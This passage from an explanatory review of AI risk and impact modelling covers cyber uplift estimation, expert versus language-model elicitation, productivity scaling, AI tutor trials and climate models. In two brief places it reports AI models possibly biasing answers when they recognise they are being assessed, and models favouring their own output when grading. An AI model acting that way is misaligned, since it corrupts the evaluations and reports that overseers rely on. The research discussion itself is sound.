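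The procedure is slow. One scenario had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to provide 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then go through them again. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Even so, they could run a human panel for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They describe these nine as a convenience sample, and people willing to spend weeks on such a study may take the danger more seriously than those who declined.

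### From estimates to a range of totals

The next task is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For chances of success, the team fits a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve that cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as damage, it uses a related curve called *PERT*, which has a lowest value, a peak and a highest value. Its average is

average = (lowest + 4 × peak + highest) ÷ 6

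Suppose the fitted curve for damage runs from $20,000 to $200,000 and peaks at the expert's best guess of $50,000. The long upper end of the range raises the average to $70,000, so the yearly harm in the first example rises from $1 million to $1.4 million. A model that multiplied only best guesses would miss this increase.

The team then runs the model many times with random inputs, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation* that Perrier also used. In each run, the computer picks one of the nine experts, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the harm. The results form a range. Using one expert at a time matters because an expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing different experts' answers would lose that connection.

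A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached to the links, combines the values in each run. SaferAI's networks start with benchmark scores, and changing a score changes every estimate that depends on it. If an attacker has to complete three steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. If a step can succeed by either of two independent routes, each with a chance of 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51. If the attacker can try only one route, the chance of success is 0.3.

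The resulting range shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. If every expert agreed that a certain attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, the model would give a narrow range around $10 million, even though the loss in any given year would be either zero or $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

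### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a better chance of success or greater damage, but never mainly from more attempts per attacker.

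The team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so this does not mean that AI helps with seven out of nine kinds of cyberattack. In at least six of the seven, the estimates of uplift came from language models instead of people. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states, where the estimated harm fell. One reason the language models gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The language models often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the damage example, narrowing the range to between $30,000 and $70,000 while keeping the peak at $50,000 would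 lower the average from $70,000 to $50,000. The estimated harm would fall by nearly 30% even though nobody had changed their best guess.

The small-company scenario has the strongest evidence, and other researchers have already reused its success probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a different attack, in which intruders take over a whole company network. The steps where AI helps most in one attack are not the steps that hold attackers back in the other. Anterola and colleagues call the result a placeholder and leave it out of their main total, but someone who later finds the number in a table might use it without that caution.

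### Language models as estimators

Unlike Ross and Ross, SaferAI compared its simulated experts with human ones, using the small-company scenario. It had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists with different backgrounds. It ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

The language model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Agreement was easier to reach here because both groups saw the same baseline values and a probability cannot exceed 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage have no such limit, and the language model's figures for these were up to 70% lower. Because the equation multiplies its three quantities, making each one 70% lower would reduce the total to less than 3% of the human figure. In the full model, the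 human panel's estimates of the increase in harm were much larger than the language model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because one model simulated them all. Sometimes they illogically gave a lower uplift for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though that system could solve all the easier ones too. The human panel also made odd judgements. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Nobody knows which group's estimates were more accurate.

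Jackson and colleagues think it is circular to use language models to estimate the dangers of language models. If a flaw in training makes a model miss some danger, a similar model's estimate may leave out the same danger. More capable models may also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which could bias their answers. Policymakers might give a model's estimates less weight than a human panel's, even if the model's estimates are accurate.

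SaferAI argues for using language models on practical grounds. Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, and a language model only has to match human experts to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. As a safeguard, one specialist checked all the language model's uplift values for implausible figures. That may catch a single strange number, but it is less likely to catch a consistent tendency to underestimate, since each figure may look reasonable by itself. Low estimates could still be good enough for ranking scenarios if they were too low by about the same proportion in each. Checking this would require human panels for more of the scenarios.

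### When there are few past attacks

Cybersecurity specialists can reason from breach reports and records of real attacks, and better data can correct a wrong estimate of any factor in the cyber model. Anterola and colleagues also tried the six steps on biological weapons but decided not to produce a number. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no usable success rate, and the number of deaths from a future one is hypothetical. The estimates in the biological model are structured opinions, with no record of outcomes to correct them.

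A period without attacks is evidence of how often they happen. If no attack of a certain kind had happened in 30 years, a steady rate of more than about one a decade would be unlikely, but we could not tell from the record whether the rate was one a century or one every thousand years. The expected harm is ten times higher at the first rate, and experts have to choose between the two by judgement.

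Experiments can provide some of the evidence that historical cases lack. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In later trials with newer models, Anthropic found that AI nearly doubled participants' scores for written laboratory procedures. However, the trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and a score for a written procedure does not give the probability of success.

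Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of such an attack require mainly information, while others depend on materials and practical skill. If attackers already get through the information stage half the time, even perfect advice can at most double their overall chance of success. This is somewhat reassuring, but only while the practical stages stay difficult, and laboratory automation may be making them easier. Treating a stage as a single obstacle also understates the risk if there are several ways past it. The modellers therefore need expert judgement on the model's structure as well as its numbers.

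### Counting news reports

If there were enough incident records, they could reduce the need for experts. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) builds a risk model directly from news stories in the OECD's archive of AI incidents. A language model labels each story with the AI system involved, its purpose, who was at risk, what went wrong and why. People check the labels and remove repeated reports of the same event. A program then counts how often the labels occur together and uses the resulting shares as probabilities.

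The team chose the language model by testing three small ones against 100 hand-labelled stories. The risk model can trace a chain of causes, for example from mistakes in labelling training data to a badly trained system and then to unfairly rejected job applicants. It can also flag systems for attention. In one example, a third of the entries for facial recognition fell into the "unacceptable" category of the European Union's AI Act, which passed a 30% threshold and triggered a warning.

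That third is a share of news reports, not a probability of harm. A system that screens passengers at hundreds of airports could account for the same share of reports as one that a single police force tried for a week. Labels that occur together in a story may have no causal connection. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources could distort the results, and suggest adding more news outlets and accounts written by experts. Even with fuller coverage of failures, the counts would leave out uses that went well. They are therefore better suited to SaferAI's first two steps, where modellers look for scenarios and causes, than to the third, where they need rates.

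### A network for setting thresholds

The other leading proposal Jackson and colleagues discuss is a Bayesian network that Jackson had developed with others. It addresses a different question, which is whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold at which somebody should act, for instance by pausing a release or ordering an audit. It represents the wider system instead of following particular attacks step by step. The network represents defences explicitly, whereas SaferAI's cyber models assume that defenders do not respond to attackers' use of AI.

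The wider view requires more judgements from experts, because every yes-or-no cause added to an outcome doubles the number of combinations they have to assess. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so neither proposal can easily represent attacks that lead to better defences, which in turn change the attacks.

Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on total harm, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $1 billion in harm a year. If sound estimates for nine scenarios added up to $1.2 billion, the total would exceed the limit. If they added up to $800 million, the regulator would not know whether the total exceeded the limit, because the omitted scenarios could add more than $200 million.

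### Do the factors move together?

SaferAI's method largely treats the four factors as independent once the AI's benchmark scores are fixed. In the attack example, suppose experts think each factor is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its original value. The average of each factor is unchanged, but the total depends on whether the factors vary together.

| | Average yearly harm | Chance that it exceeds $5 million |
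|---|---|---|
| Each factor varies independently | $1 million | about 6% |
| All four rise and fall together | about $2.6 million | 50% |

Experts could agree on the figure for every factor and still be wrong about the total by a factor of 2.5 if they ignore connections between the factors. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is often good at others, and a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Other connections work in the opposite direction. Heavy losses, for example, give companies a reason to improve their security, which lowers the chance of success. Ignoring the connections can therefore make the estimate too low or too high.

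Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and partly address it. They ask experts for the probability of each step assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so multiplying the probabilities is valid if the experts actually make that assumption. They also tie all the estimates to benchmark scores, which captures some of the common influence of AI ability, and draw from one expert at a time, which captures some of the rest. These measures work better for the steps within an attack than for the links between the number of attackers, their success and the damage.

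The team could have represented those links with a copula, which Perrier used to make the stages of a delivery business vary together. It chose not to because each link needs another estimate, and the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues agree that badly estimated links can do more harm than good. Still, modellers could run the extreme cases in the table without asking experts anything more, which would show readers how much the result depends on the assumption.

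### Are benchmarks good enough?

The two benchmarks test technical hacking skills, but many attacks begin by deceiving a person. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for deception, so its estimators had to infer from hacking tasks how convincing an AI system's messages would be. The largest uplift in the study, for the phishing scenario, therefore comes from a language model's guess about how skill at hacking puzzles carries over to writing persuasive emails. The result may well be right, since other evidence also suggests that AI writes convincing messages, but the benchmark scores add little support for it.

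Each factor also depends on only one benchmark, although several abilities may affect it. With two benchmarks and five levels on each, an expert would have to judge 25 combinations per factor instead of five. SaferAI addresses this by dividing an attack into steps narrow enough for one benchmark to cover, and later by combining several benchmarks into an overall measure of ability.

Murray and colleagues would prefer trials that directly compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage, so they use benchmarks. Benchmarks also let them ask about AI systems that do not exist yet, but only while scores can still rise. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on Cybench had reached about 93% by July 2026. They replaced Cybench as their main indicator with a simulated company network in which an AI system has to complete 32 steps. This exercise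 is closer to a real attack and leaves less for experts to infer, though the simulated company has no staff to deceive.

### Why not just ask about the outcome?

A simpler procedure would be to describe an AI system to the experts in full and ask how much harm they expect it to cause in a year. They could use everything they know about the system, not just a benchmark score, and allow for things the equation omits, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method or governments intervening when losses become severe. If these factors affect total harm more than the exact chance of completing one step does, careful estimates for each step will not produce a good estimate of the total.

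Murray and colleagues reply that a broad question forces an expert to weigh many things at once, which makes the answer less accurate. They also worry that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different attack. Specialists in SaferAI's workshops said narrower questions were easier to reason about. Elicitation studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which did not concern AI, also support breaking questions into parts.

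Their own paper also explains that when modellers spell out how an attack works, they inevitably miss some of the ways it could happen, whereas an expert's overall judgement may include them. Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. If nine experts accept every factor but reject the total, they disagree with how the modellers combined the factors, and a study that never asks them about the total will not reveal this disagreement.

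SaferAI has said it would like to use both approaches and compare them, but has lacked the time and money. A basic version would take little extra work, since a panel that has already spent weeks on 50 estimates could also estimate the total directly. That estimate may well be better than the equation's, at least while the equation leaves out how attackers and defenders respond. But it would not show a company which step of an attack to block, or a regulator whether the danger comes from more criminals or from more capable ones.

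## How are findings from particular places scaled up to the world?

The nine specialists on SaferAI's human panel spent weeks estimating the harm from one kind of attack on one size of company. Most evidence about AI is just as specific, coming from a call centre, a group of schools or a set of test tasks, for example, while governments want to know about whole countries. *Scaling up* means using such findings to estimate an effect for an economy or for the world. Economists have done much of this work, mainly to find out how much AI will raise productivity, which is what people produce with a given amount of labour and equipment.

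### From tasks to an economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave an influential early estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a short formula:

productivity gain = share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about small improvements. If electricity makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper to produce, the whole economy gains about 0.2%.

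Acemoglu started from a study's estimate that AI could speed up about 20% of the work in the US economy. A study of computer vision suggested that only 23% of such work would be worth automating within ten years, which left 4.6% of all work. Acemoglu then averaged the results of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

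These inputs describe the AI of 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. But the calculation shows how much an estimate for a whole economy can depend on a few studies. The 23% is for systems that recognise images, but Acemoglu applied it to systems that write text. The 27% comes from two kinds of work, and he applied it to all the others.

### Why later estimates are higher

Economists at the OECD kept the approach but gave adoption its own place in the formula:

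productivity gain = share of work that AI could speed up × share of firms using it × average gain on that work

*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) uses this method to estimate the gain in US total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. This measure, which Acemoglu also uses, takes account of equipment as well as labour. The gain corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points a year in output per worker.

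The following year, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the estimate to six more countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They used the average of the three most precisely measured effects from experiments, a gain of 30%. They judged that AI could speed up 50 to 80% of tasks in sectors such as finance, but only about 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They assumed that AI would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms were left to adopt it. They based the slow version of the curve on electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. On these curves, between 30 and about 60% of American firms would use AI in their core business by 2034.

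Suppose, for illustration, that AI could speed up 40% of all work, 40% of firms used it, and the gain was 30%. Productivity would rise by 4.8% over ten years, about seven times Acemoglu's figure. Compared with Acemoglu's estimate, twice as much work is open to AI, nearly twice as much of that work uses it, and the gain is twice as large. The gain is larger mainly because it includes more than labour, since the experiments gave similar averages, 27% and 30%. Acemoglu counted only the saving in labour, whereas Filippucci and colleagues reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office.

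In November 2025, Anthropic estimated a much higher figure from 100,000 conversations with its Claude models. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The estimated time savings averaged about 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, weighted the tasks by working time and wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

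| Estimate | Work that AI could speed up | Adoption after ten years | Gain on that work | Yearly gain in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | About 20% of tasks | 23% of those tasks | 27% of labour costs | About 0.1 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025) | 10–80%, depending on the sector | 15–60% of firms, depending on the country | 30% | 0.2–1.3 points |
| Anthropic (November 2025) | Tasks found in its users' conversations | 100% | 80% less time | 1.8 points |

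Nearly all of the difference between the lowest and highest estimates comes from two inputs, how much time AI saves on a task and how many people will use it. Anthropic adds up gains as logarithms, so an 80% time saving counts as 161% and a 30% gain as 26%. Using the OECD's 30% gain in Anthropic's calculation would reduce its estimate from 1.8 points to about 0.3. Also using 40% adoption would reduce it to about 0.1, which is Acemoglu's result.

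The 80% is probably too high for the work it covers. Anthropic notes that earlier experiments mostly found savings of 14 to 56%, and one found a loss, though some tested older models. The conversations don't record how long people spend checking or correcting Claude's work afterwards. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so a sample of conversations is unrepresentative in the same way as a school that volunteers for a trial. But the calculation assumes that AI's abilities stay fixed for ten years, which makes it too low as a forecast, and Anthropic says it is not meant as one.

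In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and allowed for failed tasks by multiplying each time saving by the task's success rate. This lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect to Claude through their own software.

The choice of which tasks to include made a bigger difference. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Lowering the cut-off to 15 raised the gain, before any allowance for failures, from 1.8 points a year to about 5. If every task gained the average 80%, the lower figure would mean that AI speeds up roughly 11% of paid work, and the higher one about 30%. Conversation counts are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because a task may be rare either because AI does it badly or because people haven't thought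 of giving it to AI. Anthropic chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between its two reports is not independent confirmation.

Another high estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which used experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project how larger models would affect their work. It puts the gain at about 20% over ten years:

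19.9% of tasks × 175.1% productivity effect × 57% labour share ≈ 20%

The projected effect of better models explains only part of the difference from Acemoglu. This version makes no allowance for tasks that are not worth automating, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the result to less than 5%. It also enters the 175% productivity gain as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does the same task in 64% less time, and entering 64% as the saving would give about 7%. Readers who compare only the final percentages would attribute the whole difference to optimism about AI.

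### Tasks that hold the others back

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes but can mislead when part of the economy improves a great deal. For example, an economy might have 100 people, half writing reports and half caring for the sick, with everyone wanting the two services in equal amounts. If AI doubles the number of reports a person can write, some writers move into care until the two services are in balance again, and the economy produces 33% more of both. A second doubling adds another 20%, and a third only 11%. Hulten's theorem, with report-writing kept at half the economy, would predict 41% each time. Output can never rise above twice its original level, however good AI becomes at writing reports, because people still have to provide the care.

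The OECD's 2024 estimate includes this effect. It adds the direct gain in each sector to a further gain when one sector's output becomes a cheaper input for another, then subtracts a loss when slow-improving sectors make up a growing share of the economy. The loss is larger if AI helps only a few sectors, such as finance and software, and people soon have as much of those services as they want.

The same thing can happen within a job. Teachers may plan lessons faster with AI but still spend as many hours in the classroom. Anthropic represented this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 1, the gain is the original 1.8 points a year. At 0.5, where tasks depend heavily on one another, it falls to 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 after also allowing for failed tasks. At 1.5, where workers can shift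 towards whatever AI does best, it rises to 2.2 to 2.6 points.

To estimate this number, researchers would have to observe what people do with the time they save, for instance through case studies of whole workplaces. An experiment on a single task cannot provide it. Ten more trials of AI-assisted writing would make the first input more precise, but the total would still be uncertain by a factor of about three.

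### Adding feedback over time

The task-to-economy formula treats AI's abilities as given, although a richer economy can spend more on improving AI. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, includes this feedback. It is structured like the integrated assessment models used in climate research and has three modules, each providing inputs to the next.

The first module turns investment into *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The second turns effective compute into automation, by determining what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them. The third combines AI, human labour and equipment to calculate how much the economy produces. Part of that output is reinvested in chips and research, and the cycle starts again. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to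 maximise the long-run value of people's consumption.

Results from this kind of model depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose, with invented figures, that every extra $100 of output pays for AI investment that later produces another $50. That $50 leads to $25 more, and so on, for a total of $200. If each $100 led to another $90 instead, the total would be $1,000, and at $95 it would be $2,000. Small errors in the evidence therefore matter much more when feedback is strong. GATE includes some constraints on growth, such as the rising cost of expanding chip production quickly, and tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit output.

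Most of what GATE leaves out is social. In the model, workers whose tasks AI takes over either switch to other tasks immediately or never work again, because it doesn't include retraining, job searches or moves to another town. Epoch AI acknowledges that research on earlier economic shocks generally found such obstacles to be large. The planner also replaces the competing companies that actually decide when to release AI systems, so the model does not produce wages or prices. The model has no rules that reserve certain work for lawyers or judges. Its tasks differ only in complexity, not in whether they are physical or mental, and no new kinds of work appear.

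A case study of how a profession kept AI out of its work could therefore enter GATE only as a change to the amount of computing power that automation requires. This would treat a social obstacle as a technical one, so more investment would appear to remove it. Some omissions make GATE's results too high, but it also leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which could make growth much faster.

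Epoch AI presents GATE as an early version of a model whose assumptions users can change, and says there is very little evidence for many of its inputs. GATE is better suited to finding out which assumptions matter than to predicting growth in a particular year.

### Places that affect one another

GATE treats the world as a single economy with one typical household. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) model the OECD and G20 economies as separate but linked by trade. They estimate each country's gains by sector, using AI's effect on tasks, the mix of industries and likely adoption. They then enter these gains into a model of world trade in which prices change and workers move between sectors. In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country.

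Because countries trade, these figures depend on what happens abroad. A country that hardly uses AI can still benefit from cheaper imports of financial or computing services. But if it exports such services, competitors that use AI will push down the price of what it sells. It may also learn to use AI from more advanced trading partners. A study of that country alone would miss these effects, as would adding up separate studies of every country.

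The calculation includes 76 economies, but the results outside the OECD and the G20 are rougher and serve mainly to complete the trade model. Even among rich countries, official surveys use different questions about AI. For Britain and Japan, the earlier G7 study had to estimate current adoption from each country's digital infrastructure, skills and industries.

Call centres show that evidence from one place can easily mislead when work moves between countries. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association there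 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times).

Both can be true, because the Philippine figure covers more than call centres and the country may be gaining work that richer countries are giving up. Suppose a company in a rich country cuts 100 jobs, replacing 60 with AI and moving 40 to Manila, for a net loss of 60. A researcher who studied only Manila would conclude that AI had not hurt employment. One who used Manila as an unaffected comparison group would overestimate the loss at 140 jobs, by adding Manila's gain of 40 to the rich country's loss of 100.

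The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the global decline. But Revelio Labs' data show that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left for other work found jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Neither of GATE's two options for displaced workers would represent these workers well.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers published three randomised trials of AI tutors within a few months of one another in 2026, which allows a direct test of external validity in education. Random assignment makes it likely that a difference between the groups in a trial is due to the tutor, but it doesn't show that the tutor would have the same effect elsewhere.

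*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports Google DeepMind's test of a tutor based on its Gemini models, in which teachers led sessions for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than students there typically gain in a year and enough to move an average student past about 10% of the others. Stronger students gained the most.

*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same courses at a US university, across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student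 down to about the 36th percentile.

Averaging the three results can hide large differences between places. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect in Tennessee was 0.05 and that each result has a standard error of 0.10, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it. The average is then −0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way if the analyst treats the trials as three measurements of the same thing. A ministry of education relying on this average would conclude with some confidence that AI tutors make little difference, even though they had large effects in opposite directions in two of the three places.

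The trials also measured different outcomes, since mathematics scores and course grades are not the same thing even after conversion into standard deviations. The Tennessee result depends on how few students used the tutor. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained 0.20 standard deviations, the average gain across everyone with access would be 0.02. That is the right figure for a school deciding whether to buy the same product and offer it in the same way, but it is little help in estimating the gain at a school that would make the tutor part of lessons.

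A *multilevel model* treats the effect in each place as a separate quantity, and estimates how much the effects vary as well as their average. It then moves each result towards the average, further if the result is uncertain:

adjusted effect = w × local result + (1 − w) × average

w = variance between places ÷ (variance between places + squared standard error)

With the illustrative figures, w is about 0.9, so the estimate for Sierra Leone changes only from 0.26 to 0.23. The prediction changes more for a school system where nobody has run a trial. The best guess is still −0.02, but the likely range runs from about −0.7 to +0.7. Even this range is too narrow, because three places are too few to estimate the variation between places well. It is more useful for a ministry to learn that the effect is still unknown than to be given a precise estimate of zero.

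To do better, the ministry needs a reason why the effects differ. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal rules for when researchers can carry, or *transport*, a result from one population to another. In the simplest case, they measure the effect in each relevant group and weight it by the size of that group in the new place:

effect in the new place = sum of (effect in each group × that group's share of the new population)

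Suppose that in a trial the stronger half of students gained 0.40 and the weaker half 0.12, an average of 0.26. In a country where only a fifth of students were as strong as the first group, the expected gain would be (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 0.18. This estimate is valid only if similar students respond the same way in both countries and the trial included every kind of student found in the second country.

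Those conditions probably don't hold here. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions with the tutor, while in Tennessee students mostly didn't use theirs. The teacher may explain the difference, but so may the software, the students' ages, or the quality of lessons without a tutor. The three trials differ in all of these at once, so reweighting can't separate their effects. A fourth trial in a new place with a different product would be less informative than a trial in one country that randomly assigned some schools to teacher-led sessions and let students in the others use the same tutor as they liked. Tutors also keep changing, so even a result that transfers well to other places will go out of date.

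### Averages that hide a threshold

A correct average can still give the wrong answer when harm begins only above a certain level. Suppose ten banks can each check 1,000 suspicious payments a day, and AI-assisted scams raise the average number received to 900 per bank. A model that uses the average will predict that every payment gets checked. But if five banks receive 1,300 each and the other five receive 500, 1,500 suspicious payments a day go unchecked. To predict this, the modeller needs to know how the payments are distributed across banks and whether one bank can help another.

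The quality of work can also have a threshold. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

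A modeller who used the index to estimate how much time AI saves would give both models the same value. This may be a large error in an office like Epoch AI's, but it could be smaller elsewhere, because a research institute is not a typical workplace.

No model met the employee standard on any task, which the averages also don't show. If an organisation can use only finished work, output scoring 82% or 65% is worth nothing until somebody repairs it. If repairs are quick, the 17-point difference could save a great deal of time. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the value of the work also depends on whose standard applies. When a model first meets the standard, its economic value may jump even if its average score has risen only slightly. An estimate that assumes a steady relationship between scores and savings would miss the jump.

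Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's success rates, which Claude judged. Anthropic used an earlier model, which may not have had this bias to the same degree. But if Claude was too generous, the estimates of 1.0 and 1.2 points a year are too high.

### Putting AI into climate models

Climate researchers already have global models and must decide where AI belongs in them. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the storylines that supply population and income projections for much of this research, largely predate the recent advances in AI. In a 2024 commentary in the journal One Earth, Carlsen and colleagues argue that AI could affect every driver in the pathways and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute. If so, modelers would have to revise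 more than the projected rate of economic growth. In the existing pathways, for example, better schooling goes with smaller families and higher incomes. AI that did much of the work of educated people could weaken the link between schooling and income, which would make the projections inconsistent with one another.

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) took a simpler approach by adding AI to DICE, a long-established model that connects the world economy to the climate. In their version, AI makes the economy grow faster by speeding up innovation and automating work. Data centres and the extra growth add emissions, but AI also cuts some emissions by making other activities more efficient. It also reduces the damage from warming, for instance through better flood warnings.

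In one of the two futures considered, AI affects growth about as much as earlier digital technology did. In the other, its effect is comparable to an industrial revolution.

| Results for 2100 with weak climate policy | DICE without the AI extension | AI like earlier digital technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
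| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |

In the first future, general economic growth adds more emissions than computing does. Estimates that count only the electricity that data centres use would miss the emissions from growth. In the second future, computing adds about twice as much as growth does.

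The results, and the claim in the paper's title, depend on weak climate policy. The carbon price in these runs starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100. Under the model's optimal carbon tax, climate costs offset less than 4% of AI's economic gains in the first future and just over 1% in the second.

The evidence for the inputs is uneven. For the future with modest growth, Ye and colleagues relied on published economic estimates, including Acemoglu's, so experiments on writing and customer service contribute, through several steps, to a projection of the temperature in 2100. For the other future, they found little direct evidence and matched growth to past industrial revolutions. They set the AI sector's starting emissions at 220 million tonnes, while published estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 ranged from 38 to 330 million tonnes.

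Ye and colleagues also ran the model 2,000 times, randomly varying three inputs, to show how uncertain the results are. These inputs concern only AI's emissions and its help in adapting to climate change, so the ranges around each future leave out uncertainty about how fast AI will make the economy grow. They acknowledge that the choice between the two futures is the deeper uncertainty. A reader who looked only at the shaded range around one curve could easily think the temperature is much better known than it is.

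DICE also treats the world as one economy, and its damage rises smoothly with the average temperature. It cannot show a harvest that fails above a certain temperature, a town that people abandon once the sea rises above its wall, or a country that suffers from the extra warming but gets little of the extra growth. The trade model's range of 0.1 to 0.95 points a year suggests that gains from AI will differ widely between countries, and DICE gives no reason to expect that the countries that gain most will be the ones that bear the climate damage.

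## Can slow and widely spread social harms be modelled?

Climate damage in DICE rises gradually as emissions build up over decades, with no starting date. Some of the harms people fear from AI would develop similarly, such as a loss of trust in news and institutions, or a growing dependence on AI for decisions people used to make themselves. Climate modellers have measurements of carbon dioxide and a physical theory that connects it to temperature, but nobody has a comparable theory of how trust grows or declines.

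### Why a chain of events fits badly

SaferAI's method multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage they do. This works because an attack has a beginning and either succeeds or fails, but a loss of trust has no attempts to count. Each convincing fake may slightly reduce people's trust in a bank or a newspaper. People who have stopped trusting their bank may ignore its genuine warnings, lose money to fraud and trust the bank even less.

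Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour-market disruption. Their Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so distrust could not be both a cause and an effect of fraud. A modeller can get round this by including a separate copy of each variable for each year. Distrust in 2027 then affects fraud in 2028, which affects distrust in 2029. Murray and colleagues left time out of their network because they were looking only one year ahead and had little data. That is reasonable for ransomware, but a year is too short for most social harms.

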